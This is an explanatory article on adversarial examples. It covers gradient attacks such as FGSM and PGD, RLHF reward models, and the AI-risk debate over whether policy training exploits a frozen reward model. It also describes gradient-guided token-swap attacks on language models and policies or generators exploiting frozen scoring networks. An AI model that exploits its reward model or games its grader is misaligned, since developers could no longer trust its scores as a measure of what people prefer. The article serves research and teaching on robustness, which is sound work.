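# Why gradient attacks on inputs find extreme exploits more readily than gradient training of weights

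## What is the difference between gradient descent on inputs and on weights?

Gradient descent reduces one number by repeatedly adjusting other numbers on which it depends. It is the standard way to train neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots. A neural network combines a list of input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, with many internal numbers called weights to produce an answer, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Training adjusts the weights until the answers fit a collection of examples. Gradient descent can also keep the weights fixed and change the input until the answer is wrong.

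Gradient descent on weights usually produces a network that behaves sensibly on ordinary data, but gradient descent on that network's inputs often makes it fail badly within a few steps. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after a change too faint for people to see. The contrast matters for AI safety because developers train language models to get high scores from a second network, and it is not obvious whether that process behaves more like ordinary training or more like an attack on the scoring network.

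### The two problems

A network with weights w maps an input x to an output f(x; w), and a loss L measures how far this output is from the correct answer y. The gradient of the loss contains a slope for each weight or pixel, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases and all the others stay fixed. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving each number a small step against its slope, and reversing the direction of these steps raises the loss.

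Weight training works on a dataset of N examples, each an input xᵢ with its right answer yᵢ, and looks for weights that make the average loss small:

minimize over w: (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Each training step changes all the weights at once and leaves the examples fixed. The gradient is usually computed from a small random batch of examples rather than the whole dataset.

An input attack starts where training ended. The attacker freezes w, picks one example (x, y) and looks for a change δ that makes the loss on that example large:

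maximize over δ: L(f(x + δ; w), y), where δ must come from an allowed set

Without the allowed set, the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner, which the network would correctly label as an airliner. To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker minimizes the loss for that answer instead of maximizing the loss for the right one.

The two problems can also be nested, with the attack inside training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes training a robust network as a search for weights that minimize the average, over examples, of the worst loss that any allowed δ can cause. The attack searches for the δ that causes that loss. Ordinary training skips this inner problem and uses the examples unchanged.

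### A linear example

A simple example is a network with three inputs and three weights, whose output is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. A positive output means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The target y is 1 for a cat, and the loss is ½(f − y)², where f − y is the error. A small change in w₁ changes the output by x₁ times as much, and a small change in x₁ changes it by w₁ times as much. The gradient for the weights is therefore the error times the input, and the gradient for the input is the error times the weights.

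Suppose w = (1, −2, 3) and a cat has x = (1, 1, 0.5). The output is 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, which has the correct sign but is below the target of 1, so the error is −0.5.

In a training step, the weight gradient is −0.5 × (1, 1, 0.5) = (−0.5, −0.5, −0.25). Moving against it with a step size of 0.2 adds (0.1, 0.1, 0.05) to the weights. In an attack step, the input gradient is −0.5 × (1, −2, 3) = (−0.5, 1, −1.5), and the attacker moves along it. The simplest version of the attack uses only the signs of the gradient and shifts each input by 0.1, which adds (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) to x.

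| | Start | After one weight step | After one input step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights w | (1, −2, 3) | (1.1, −1.9, 3.05) | (1, −2, 3) |
| Input x | (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.9, 1.1, 0.4) |
| Output f | 0.5 | 0.725 | −0.1 |
| Loss | 0.125 | 0.038 | 0.605 |
| Answer | cat | cat | dog |

Neither step changes any weight or input by more than 0.1. The weight step brings the output closer to its target and also shifts the output for similar inputs. The input step changes the classification from cat to dog and leaves the network unchanged. The input step moves the output further in this example (0.6 against 0.225) because the chosen weights are mostly larger than the inputs, and other numbers could reverse the result.

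Real networks stack many layers of such sums, with simple nonlinear functions between them. The slopes multiply from layer to layer, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes them, working backwards from the loss. It finds the slopes for the weights of every layer and, if it continues to the end, for the input too. An attacker who has the weights can therefore find the input's slopes with the same algorithm the trainer used.

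### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for images that a network misclassifies after a barely perceptible change found by optimizing the input. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Finding it exactly was impractical, so they minimized a weighted sum of the change's size and the loss for the wrong label, adjusting the weighting until the label flipped.

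Optimized changes to an input reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to 0% using optimized changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label.

Most later attacks instead limit the size of the change in advance and make the loss as large as possible within that limit. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and is measured with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. The max norm is the largest change to any single entry. The Euclidean norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack on the cat above has a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of about 0.17. Under the max norm, a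 budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε at once.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many proposed defenses, described the shift to a simpler attack method in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* (2025). His own early attack used elaborate optimization. A hard limit on each pixel worked nearly as well and was far simpler, and it became the usual choice.

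A small budget in this sense only approximates "people would not notice". Mądry and colleagues point out in their lecture notes that small rotations and shifts also fool networks, though they can change many pixels by a lot, and that the right set of allowed changes depends on the task.

### One step or many

The cheapest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method:

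x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

If the loss were linear near x, each pixel would contribute separately to the increase in loss. The max norm lets each pixel change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the best step changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, however gentle the slope. The Euclidean norm limits the pixels' combined change, so the best step follows the gradient, and pixels with steeper slopes change more. *Parseval Networks* (2017) derives the Euclidean step from the same linear approximation.

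The approximation is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. After one sign step with ε = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is ink, it misclassified 99%, though people can still read the altered digits easily. With the same ε on all ten digits, a shallow classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a deeper network 89.4%. The number of pixels helps explain why such small changes are enough.

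In deep networks the slope bends, and a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent repeats the sign step with a smaller step size α and, after each step, pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to the edge:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∂L/∂x), between x − ε and x + ε)

The gradient is recalculated at each new point. Projected gradient descent climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. It is much stronger than the one-step method. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. With changes limited to 8 on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, the one-step method cut accuracy to 32.7%, and projected gradient descent cut it to 3.5%.

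The loss of a deep network as a function of its input has many separate peaks, so the repeated version could get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, and the loss leveled off after a small number of steps. They compare this with a common belief about training, that the many low points a network's weights can settle into have much the same loss. In both problems, following the local slope is good enough in practice, although no theorem guarantees it.

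In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini explained that researchers attacking a model do "the exact same gradient descent" as in training, but with gradients for the input instead of the parameters. He summarized this as "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." He contrasted this with ordinary compiled software, where nobody can find bugs by following a gradient. He told The Cognitive Revolution that about 10 steps can be enough to attack a network with no defenses, and that even 1,000 steps take only a minute or two on a model of reasonable size.

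Carlini himself notes limits to this remark. Gradients can mislead an attacker. In the same talk, he demonstrated a published defense whose measured accuracy rose under attack, then fell to 5% when he reversed the direction of the search. Text is also harder to attack than images, because a word cannot change by a hundredth. Attacks on language models use the gradient to suggest which tokens (words or pieces of words) to swap, then run the model to check whether the swap helped. Carlini estimated that one such attack takes an hour or more.

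### Policies and reward models

Language models add a setting in which one network trains against another. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model that produces actions, and training makes the actions that earn high reward more likely. For a chatbot the action is a whole response to a prompt, and no formula says how good a response is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, fills the gap with a reward model, which is a second network that learns to score responses as people would. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

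1. People wrote model answers, and the language model learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. People ranked several of the model's responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned to predict which response they would prefer.
3. The language model, now the policy, answered 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to raise the reward model's scores.

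No person judges the responses in the third step. The reward model stays frozen while the policy trains against it, although Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, train a new reward model and repeat the process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". He also describes RLHF as one of a wider set of methods, which includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and no reward model is needed.

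A policy that maximizes the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty. With θ for the policy's weights and r for the frozen reward model's score, it reads:

maximize over θ: average of r(prompt, response) − β · KL(policy, reference model)

The reference model is usually the policy before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's, and it is zero when the two are the same. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

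The table sets this third setting beside the other two.

| | Weight training | Input attack | Policy training against a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free variables | The network's weights w | The change δ to one input | The policy's weights θ |
| Constraints | None on the size of the change, as a rule; one set of weights must serve every example | δ must stay within the budget ε | No hard limit, as a rule; a penalty β · KL for moving away from the reference model; one set of weights must serve every prompt |
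| Objective | Low average loss over a dataset | High loss on one example, or low loss for a chosen wrong answer | High average score from the reward model, less the penalty |
| What is frozen | The examples and their right answers | The network's weights | The reward model, the reference model and the set of prompts |
| What counts as success | Right answers on new examples of the same kind | One input within the budget that the network gets wrong | Responses that people prefer, for which the score stands in |

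## Who draws the contrast, and what is it meant to show about AI risk?

The contrast between training and attack entered the debate over AI risk through an argument about pictures of faces. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that AI systems more capable than people would probably cause a disaster. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could end humanity, had argued that omitting one component from a machine's goals could ruin the result. For example, a machine whose goals lacked boredom might fill the future with repeats of one perfect moment.

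Grace answered that systems trained on many examples rarely make this kind of mistake. A face without a nose does not look human, but programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She pointed to a website of computer-generated faces, almost none of which had an unusual shape, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She thought people leave things out when they work from memory, as when a child draws a face without a nose or someone writes down human values and forgets boredom. If an AI learned her values as well as current systems learn faces, she thought it might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

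### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". His reply depends on how such websites make their pictures, which is with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator, which scores how much a picture looks like a real photograph. During training, the discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated ones, while the generator learns to raise the discriminator's score. After training, the generator makes faces without the discriminator.

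Commenters in the discussion that followed understood "maximally face-like" in two ways. One took it to mean the generator's most probable picture, generated it by setting all the random numbers to zero, and got an ordinary face. Others took it to mean the picture that the discriminator, or some other face detector, scores highest. Finding that picture requires an input attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and they expected the result to be an off-manifold input, unlike anything a camera would produce.

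Soares's defenders argued that the high-scoring picture is the relevant one for AI risk, because a system that chooses actions by their scores will pick whatever scores highest. One of them compared this to writing an essay. A language model's most probable essay may be one word long, so someone who wants a good essay needs a way to judge quality that stays reliable when a writer optimizes against it.

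Critics objected that nobody makes faces by maximizing a score. Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a realistic picture remains. Giving them more computation makes the pictures more realistic rather than pushing them toward an extreme of face-likeness. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who had criticized Grace's argument in a recorded conversation, replied, "The technique is not used precisely because people know it would fail." In that conversation he had described a talk on protein design. The naive method, which produced garbage, was to train a network to predict a property of proteins, freeze the network, and search for the protein with the best prediction.

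By this point the two sides agreed that sampling from a trained generator gives good faces and maximizing a detector's score gives bad ones, but they disagreed about which procedure a future AI would resemble. Erdil's main critic imagined a planner built like a diffusion model, which would produce realistic plans and use a scoring network to steer among them. If the scoring network were too weak, the planner would fail differently, like an image generator that returns a realistic picture of a corpse when asked for a happy person. The critic proposed to keep retraining the scoring network as the planner improved.

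The critic partly acknowledged a drawback of this proposal. He reported that in experiments with diffusion planners, giving the scoring network more influence produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. Another participant argued that staying close to familiar examples does little harm for faces, because a good face is a typical face. A plan that improves on anything people have done is by definition atypical, so a planner that stays close to human examples may never find it.

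Erdil added two differences between faces and plans. People recognize a bad face almost perfectly, but they can mistake a harmful plan for a good one. One monstrous face in a million is tolerable on a website, whereas a single bad decision by a powerful system could do great harm. Both differences would matter regardless of how gradient descent treats weights.

Erdil was attacking one argument, not defending Yudkowsky's conclusion. He said in the conversation that he was less worried about AI than Grace was, and he later criticized Yudkowsky and Soares directly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025).

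### A prediction about a frozen discriminator

One commenter proposed a way to test the dispute, predicting that if developers stop training the discriminator and keep training the generator, the generator will start to produce strange, nonhuman images. Erdil had described the same effect in his conversation as a known problem with GANs. The generator eventually finds a defect in the fixed discriminator and concentrates on exploiting it.

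The prediction matters because it mixes the two uses of gradient descent. The free variables are the generator's weights, as in ordinary training, but the objective is a high score from a frozen network, as in an attack. Write G for the generator, θ for its weights, z for its random numbers and D for the discriminator's score. In simplified form, the input search and the generator's training are:

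maximize over x: D(x)

maximize over θ: average over z of D(G(z; θ))

Suppose x* is the picture with the highest score. The average in the second problem can never exceed D(x*), and a sufficiently flexible generator could reach that value by producing x* for every z. If x* is a grotesque exploit, the best possible generator produces only that exploit, so having to do well on average over many values of z gives no protection.

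Any protection must therefore come from the path gradient descent takes. Training starts from weights that already generate faces, and each step changes the pictures for many values of z at once. Training may stop, or developers may stop it, long before it gets near x*.

Grace's faces are only weak evidence about training against a frozen scoring network. Their generator trained against a discriminator that kept learning too, so when the generator began to exploit a defect, the discriminator could learn to reject the resulting pictures. The good faces on the website are thus evidence about training against a scoring network that receives fresh corrections.

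The commenter drew a parallel with a type of reinforcement learning in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good they are. If people stop supplying the labels that keep the critic accurate, the actor can find actions that the critic wrongly rates highly. The commenter offered no experiment. Pathak (2023), in *Sequential Training of GANs Against GAN Classifiers Reveals Correlated Knowledge Gaps*, later found that a face generator could fool held-out classifiers without any change in image quality, so an exploit does not have to look strange.

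### Does an exploit need an adversary?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, gave a more general reason for optimism in 2023. He was responding to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky argued that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Yudkowsky recommends a "security mindset", the habit of designing a system as if an opponent will look for every weakness. Pope replied that training an AI to have good values is different from computer security because it usually involves no intelligent opponent searching for flaws.

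Pope argued that a defense that stops 99% of new attacks on a computer system will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. He thought a training method that produces good values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat the method. He acknowledged that users attack finished models, but he saw no sign of ChatGPT steering ordinary conversations toward inputs that would make it break its own rules. People also have inputs that would make them act badly, such as extreme pain, and they try to avoid them. In his view, an AI with good values could also avoid such inputs, and would not need to withstand every possible attack.

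An exploit does not require a hostile trainer, which is the idea Pope's argument works against. The fast gradient sign method has no intelligence, and it finds errors because its objective rewards them. Training a policy to raise the score of a frozen reward model could reward errors in the same way, without anyone intending it. Pope partly anticipated this. He said that to avoid bad values, developers should not reward an AI for bad actions, and he granted that this is hard when the reward comes from a learned function whose exact shape they do not know. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has argued against designs in which an agent searches for whatever a grader rates highest.

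*Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* does not name Pope, but it answers the same kind of skepticism in another way. The essay describes the older picture, in which a generator proposes plans until one fools an evaluator, as unnatural, since developers could build a generator that only proposes plans similar to past ones. It attributes the pressure to learning itself. Developers rely on assumptions, such as that the training data contain nothing harmful, and they train a system to work out what is true. If an assumption is false, a more capable system is more likely to expose the problem. For example, developers might delete a dangerous fact from the data but leave a gap from which a good enough learner could infer it.

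The essay's argument is a reason to worry about any system that learns well, whatever method trains it. It does not explain the contrast between weights and inputs, because it gives no reason to expect gradient descent on weights to find more or fewer errors in a scoring network than gradient descent on an input would.

### Can training remove the squiggles?

Zack Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) quotes a 2018 discussion between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. Christiano had proposed building advanced AI with ordinary machine learning methods, and Yudkowsky said one of his two critical disagreements was that those methods would be hard to make robust.

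Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, meaning that some special inputs would look like ordinary training data and still get the wrong answer, as adversarial examples do. He doubted that, before developers tried to build human-level AI, anyone would remove the squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and he did not think more computing power would be enough to remove them. He still favored trying, and recommended giving Ian Goodfellow, who co-invented the fast gradient sign method, $1 billion if he could use it productively.

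Christiano thought the problem was probably scale. A network that classifies every slightly altered photograph correctly has to be larger than one that gets most of them right, and it needs more data. He expected adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training process, to make a large enough network robust, given enough data. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Davis leans cautiously toward Christiano, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers to resist small attacks and then attacked them with larger changes, up to 30 on a scale where two typical photographs differ by about 130. The altered pictures also changed the judgments of people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. This suggests that robust training had made the classifiers respond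 to images more as people do.

The experiment does not show that the same remedy would work for a network that scores plans. A commenter on Davis's essay points out that adversarial training needs a list of allowed changes and a correct answer for each altered input. Trainers can assume that a small change to a photograph leaves its label the same, but no comparable rule exists for plans. A powerful optimizer might propose any plan at all, and the people supplying the answers may have blind spots.

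In this exchange, training leaves flaws that a later search finds. Davis explains that a function that judges nearly all natural inputs correctly is still unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural inputs. In the passages Davis quotes, neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano addresses the separate question of whether weight training can itself be such a search.

### Three versions of the claim

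None of these arguments explicitly includes the claim that gradient descent is conservative when it adjusts weights. Yudkowsky comes closest in the 2018 exchange, where he says that we can assume "the neutrality of gradient descent" but could not assume the same of a much more powerful optimizer. A neutral process has no aims of its own, but it can still move far toward an exploit if the objective rewards one. In the same comment, Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to leave squiggles.

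The claim is therefore a reconstruction. It combines Grace's observation that trained generators make normal faces, Pope's point that training has no adversary, and the ease with which an input search finds failures. It can mean at least three things:

1. Training finds no exploits. Gradient descent on weights does not produce networks that score well while failing at the intended task.
2. Training finds milder exploits. Its outputs stay closer to ordinary ones than the results of an input search against the same scoring network.
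3. Training finds exploits only under certain objectives. It is safe when the targets are right answers, for example, but not when the target is a high score from a frozen network.

Nobody in the dispute claims that training finds no exploits. One clear case of a policy exploiting its reward model would refute that claim, but adversarial examples do not, because a separate search finds them after training has ended.

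A fair test of the claim that training weights finds milder exploits would optimize both an input and a policy against the same frozen network until they reached similar scores. Otherwise, a difference in how strange their outputs are might only reflect a difference in optimization effort. If a generator trained against a frozen discriminator produced strange images, that would be evidence against the claim.

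If the objective is what matters, the choice between optimizing weights and optimizing inputs is less important than it seems. A generator trained against a frozen discriminator then counts as an attack, even though the optimizer adjusts its weights. This is compatible with the claim that training weights finds milder exploits, since a policy might exploit its reward model and still produce fairly ordinary text.

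The versions have different practical consequences. If training found no exploits, developers could freeze a reward model and train against it indefinitely. If it finds only mild ones, people may have more trouble noticing them, because a slightly misleading answer stands out less than gibberish. If exploits depend on the objective, safety depends on how accurately the reward model scores the policy's new outputs and how often developers correct it with fresh human judgments.

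## Why can a tiny change to an input overturn a network's answer?

A network receives a photograph as many thousands of numbers, and its answer depends on all of them. An attacker can change every number by an amount too small to see and choose the direction of each change so that the effects add up. In the earlier example with three inputs, changing the answer from cat to dog required a change of 0.1 to each input. With thousands of inputs, much smaller changes have the same effect.

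### Many small changes that add up

Image networks often take photographs of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values per pixel, or d = 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear unit, a weighted sum like the earlier three-input network, gives each number a weight of either 1/√d or −1/√d, about 0.0026 in size. Developers usually start training with random weights of roughly this size because this keeps the output about the same size however many inputs the unit has.

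Now change every pixel value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each change has the same sign as its weight, every product is positive and the output shifts by

d × 0.01 × 1/√d = 0.01 × √d ≈ 3.9

If the signs are random, most of the products cancel. A sum of d random terms typically grows with √d rather than d, so the shift is only about

√d × 0.01 × 1/√d = 0.01

The matched change has √d (about 388) times the effect of the random one, although both change each pixel by the same amount. When the weights have random signs, the unit's output for an ordinary photograph usually lies between −1 and 1. A shift of 3.9 in the right direction will almost always reverse the sign of such an output, but a shift of 0.01 rarely will. The fast gradient sign method produces the matched change in a single step.

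In a deep network, the slopes of the loss take the place of the weights, and changing each pixel by up to ε can raise the loss by roughly

ε × (|slope₁| + |slope₂| + … + |slope_d|)

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) studies how this sum depends on the number of pixels, d. It proves that the vulnerability of standard networks built from ReLU units, which output zero in place of any negative sum, grows in proportion to √d. This result hardly depends on how the layers are arranged. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d, but they overlooked that typical weights get smaller as the number of inputs grows. Starting with even smaller weights would not solve the problem, because the signal would then die out in a deep network.

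The proof covers only networks with random starting weights, so the researchers also tested trained ones. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained a network for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength. Copying pixels adds no information, and accuracy stayed the same, but the sum of the slopes still grew with √d and the networks became easier to attack. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it, but accuracy then began to fall.

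During training, the slopes shrank on the training images but grew on new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from its training examples, a network may return to slopes like those it started with, as one would expect if training never changes the weights in some directions.

### Concentration of measure

A second explanation concerns the space of possible inputs rather than the network. It relies on concentration of measure, the fact that in many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any boundary that cuts it in half.

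On an ordinary globe with a radius of 1, the southern hemisphere and a strip 0.1 wide just north of the equator together cover 55% of the surface. In 500 dimensions they cover at least 94%, and widening the strip to 0.2 raises the share above 99.99%. This happens because the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each of 500 coordinates is typically about 0.045 in size. A point far from the equator needs a much larger north-south coordinate, which is very rare. Any other region that covers half the sphere has at least as much of the surface within a given distance of it as a hemisphere does.

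In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for the consequences in an artificial task. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, and the network has to tell whether its distance from the center is 1 or 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

They then attacked the network from random points with projected gradient descent. They didn't limit how far a point could move, but they rescaled it after each step to its original distance from the center, so the attack visited only valid inputs with the same right answer. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Errors were so rare that 20 million random tests found none, yet a typical input was much closer to an error than to any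 other typical input. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier for these spheres. If it errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the average that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives about 0.23, so making errors 100,000 times rarer little more than doubles the distance. The best possible arrangement gathers all the errors in a cap around one pole, but even a cap that covers a small share of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

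Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that their distances came close to this limit, so the networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed. On this task, a few errors anywhere were enough to make most inputs vulnerable, and training had not put the errors in unusually bad places.

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) generalized the argument in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They considered any classifier on a sphere and any class to which it assigns at most half of the surface. For a random example of that class, the chance that the classifier either gets it wrong or changes its answer within a distance ε is at least

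1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

V is the class's highest density relative to that of an even spread over the sphere. The exponential term shrinks quickly as n grows, so nearly every example becomes vulnerable unless V grows just as quickly. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their result is strongest for Euclidean distance and weak for the more widely used max norm.

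Photographs of one kind of object are far from evenly spread over the space of possible images. Neighboring pixels usually have similar values, so photographs occupy a tiny part of that space and V may be enormous. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object to such theorems for this reason. Higher resolution makes neighboring pixels even more alike and should make classification easier, so they look for the fault in the classifiers instead of the images.

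Shafahi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about resolution. They proved that enlarging handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels does not worsen the vulnerability that no classifier can avoid. If the digits become twice as wide and high, the change needed to fool every possible classifier doubles in Euclidean length, and so does the length of the image itself. Ordinary classifiers still became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to training.

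How easily a network can be fooled seems to depend more on the variety of the images than on their number of pixels. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 photographs (3,136 and 3,072), but networks that classify the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues take this as a sign that more varied images put a lower limit on how robust any network can be, though they cannot calculate that limit for real photographs.

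Human vision is a further reason to doubt that the theorems explain why the network labeled the altered pig an airliner. The theorems apply to every way of dividing images into classes, including the way a person would do it. If they implied that tiny changes could overturn the answer for photographs, most pictures of pigs could be changed imperceptibly so that people no longer recognized them. People don't seem to be fooled this easily, which suggests that a much more robust classifier is possible.

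Errors are not inevitable even on the spheres, because the limit on distance applies only to a classifier that makes some errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies points on the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. The method links points that are closer together than a chosen threshold. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about 1.41r apart, so a suitable threshold links a new point on the inner sphere to the training points there, but links one on the outer sphere to almost no training points. A small change to the new point does not alter these links.

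For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but lay an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors lay only 1.3 away on average. A network with the same accuracy could therefore be much more robust, as far as geometry is concerned.

### Why one step is enough in a random network

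Other theorems concern a fixed input and a network with random weights, so they need no assumption about how photographs are distributed. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved that for most random ReLU networks whose layers narrow rapidly, gradient descent on the input finds a small change that reverses the network's answer. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one step is enough for random two-layer networks across a very large range of widths.

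Their argument compares three quantities for an input with Euclidean length √d, which means that its entries are typically about 1 in size:

1. The network's output is a sum of many terms with random signs. Most of them cancel, so the output stays near zero, at a size that does not grow with d.
2. The gradient of the output with respect to the input has a length that does not shrink as d grows.
3. The gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than √d, because a short move switches few ReLU units on or off. The network is therefore almost linear in this region.

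Moving a distance η against the gradient lowers a positive output by about η times the gradient's length. Since neither the output nor the gradient's length depends much on the input dimension d, a fixed distance is enough to push the output below zero. The input has length √d, so the change is about 1/√d as long as the input. An ordinary input produces only a small output because it is almost perpendicular to the gradient, whereas an attack moves directly against the gradient.

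Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. The number of layers has to stay fixed as d grows, and no layer can be extremely narrow compared with the others. They also found that the result doesn't hold for random networks with enough layers, because these give almost the same output for every input, so no small change can overturn their answer.

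### What training changes

Training does not always remove the weakness that comes from random weights. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two-layer networks in lazy training, where a network has so many units that it can fit its data while each unit's weights stay very close to their random starting values. Theorists often study this case because they can prove that such networks learn well. One gradient step on the input still reverses these networks' answers. For an attack whose size relative to the input is about 1/√d, ignoring slowly growing factors, the error rate is at least 90%.

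This holds for any training method that leaves the weights this close to their starting values, including adversarial training. But the theorem requires at least d^2.4 units for an input of d values, or about 2.7 trillion units for an image with 150,528 pixel values. It therefore describes a mathematical limit rather than any network in use. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, networks became more robust when their weights could move further from their starting values.

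Moving further does not guarantee robustness either. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks that gradient descent trains with extremely small steps until they fit every example. The paper assumes that the training examples point in nearly perpendicular directions and are fewer than the input dimensions. Under these conditions, a robust network exists, but training reaches a fragile one.

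A simple version of the argument has d examples of length √d, each along its own axis, half in a positive class and half in a negative class. One solution gives each example its own unit, with a threshold set so that the unit activates only near that example. An attacker has to move an input at least √d/2 before any other unit activates. A second solution keeps the units' directions but halves their weights and removes the thresholds. It classifies every example equally well, but each example now sits exactly where all the other units begin to activate. A small move toward all the examples of the opposite class activates half of the units at once, and their combined effect reverses the answer.

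A move of length 2√2, about 2.8, can reverse the second solution's answer however large d is. The first solution withstands any move shorter than 50 when d is 10,000. Gradient descent favors networks like the second because, among networks that fit the data by a given margin, it tends toward those with smaller weights. In the general theorem, the same change, added or subtracted according to the class, reverses the network's answer on every training example. Vardi and colleagues could prove this only for small datasets, but in experiments the change also reversed almost all the answers when there were far more examples than dimensions.

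Gilmer and colleagues found that training can introduce errors into a network that had none. For the spheres, they used a simpler network whose boundary between the classes is a stretched sphere with 500 adjustable widths, which let them check whether it made any errors. They started it at a setting with no errors and trained it from there. The average loss fell while the worst loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors. The network improved on typical inputs by becoming wrong on very rare ones, which add almost nothing to the average loss. When the network was trained from an ordinary start on a million examples, most of the widths ended up wrong, but their errors canceled out so well on random inputs that 20 million tests found no mistake.

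### The set of images that a network assigns to one class

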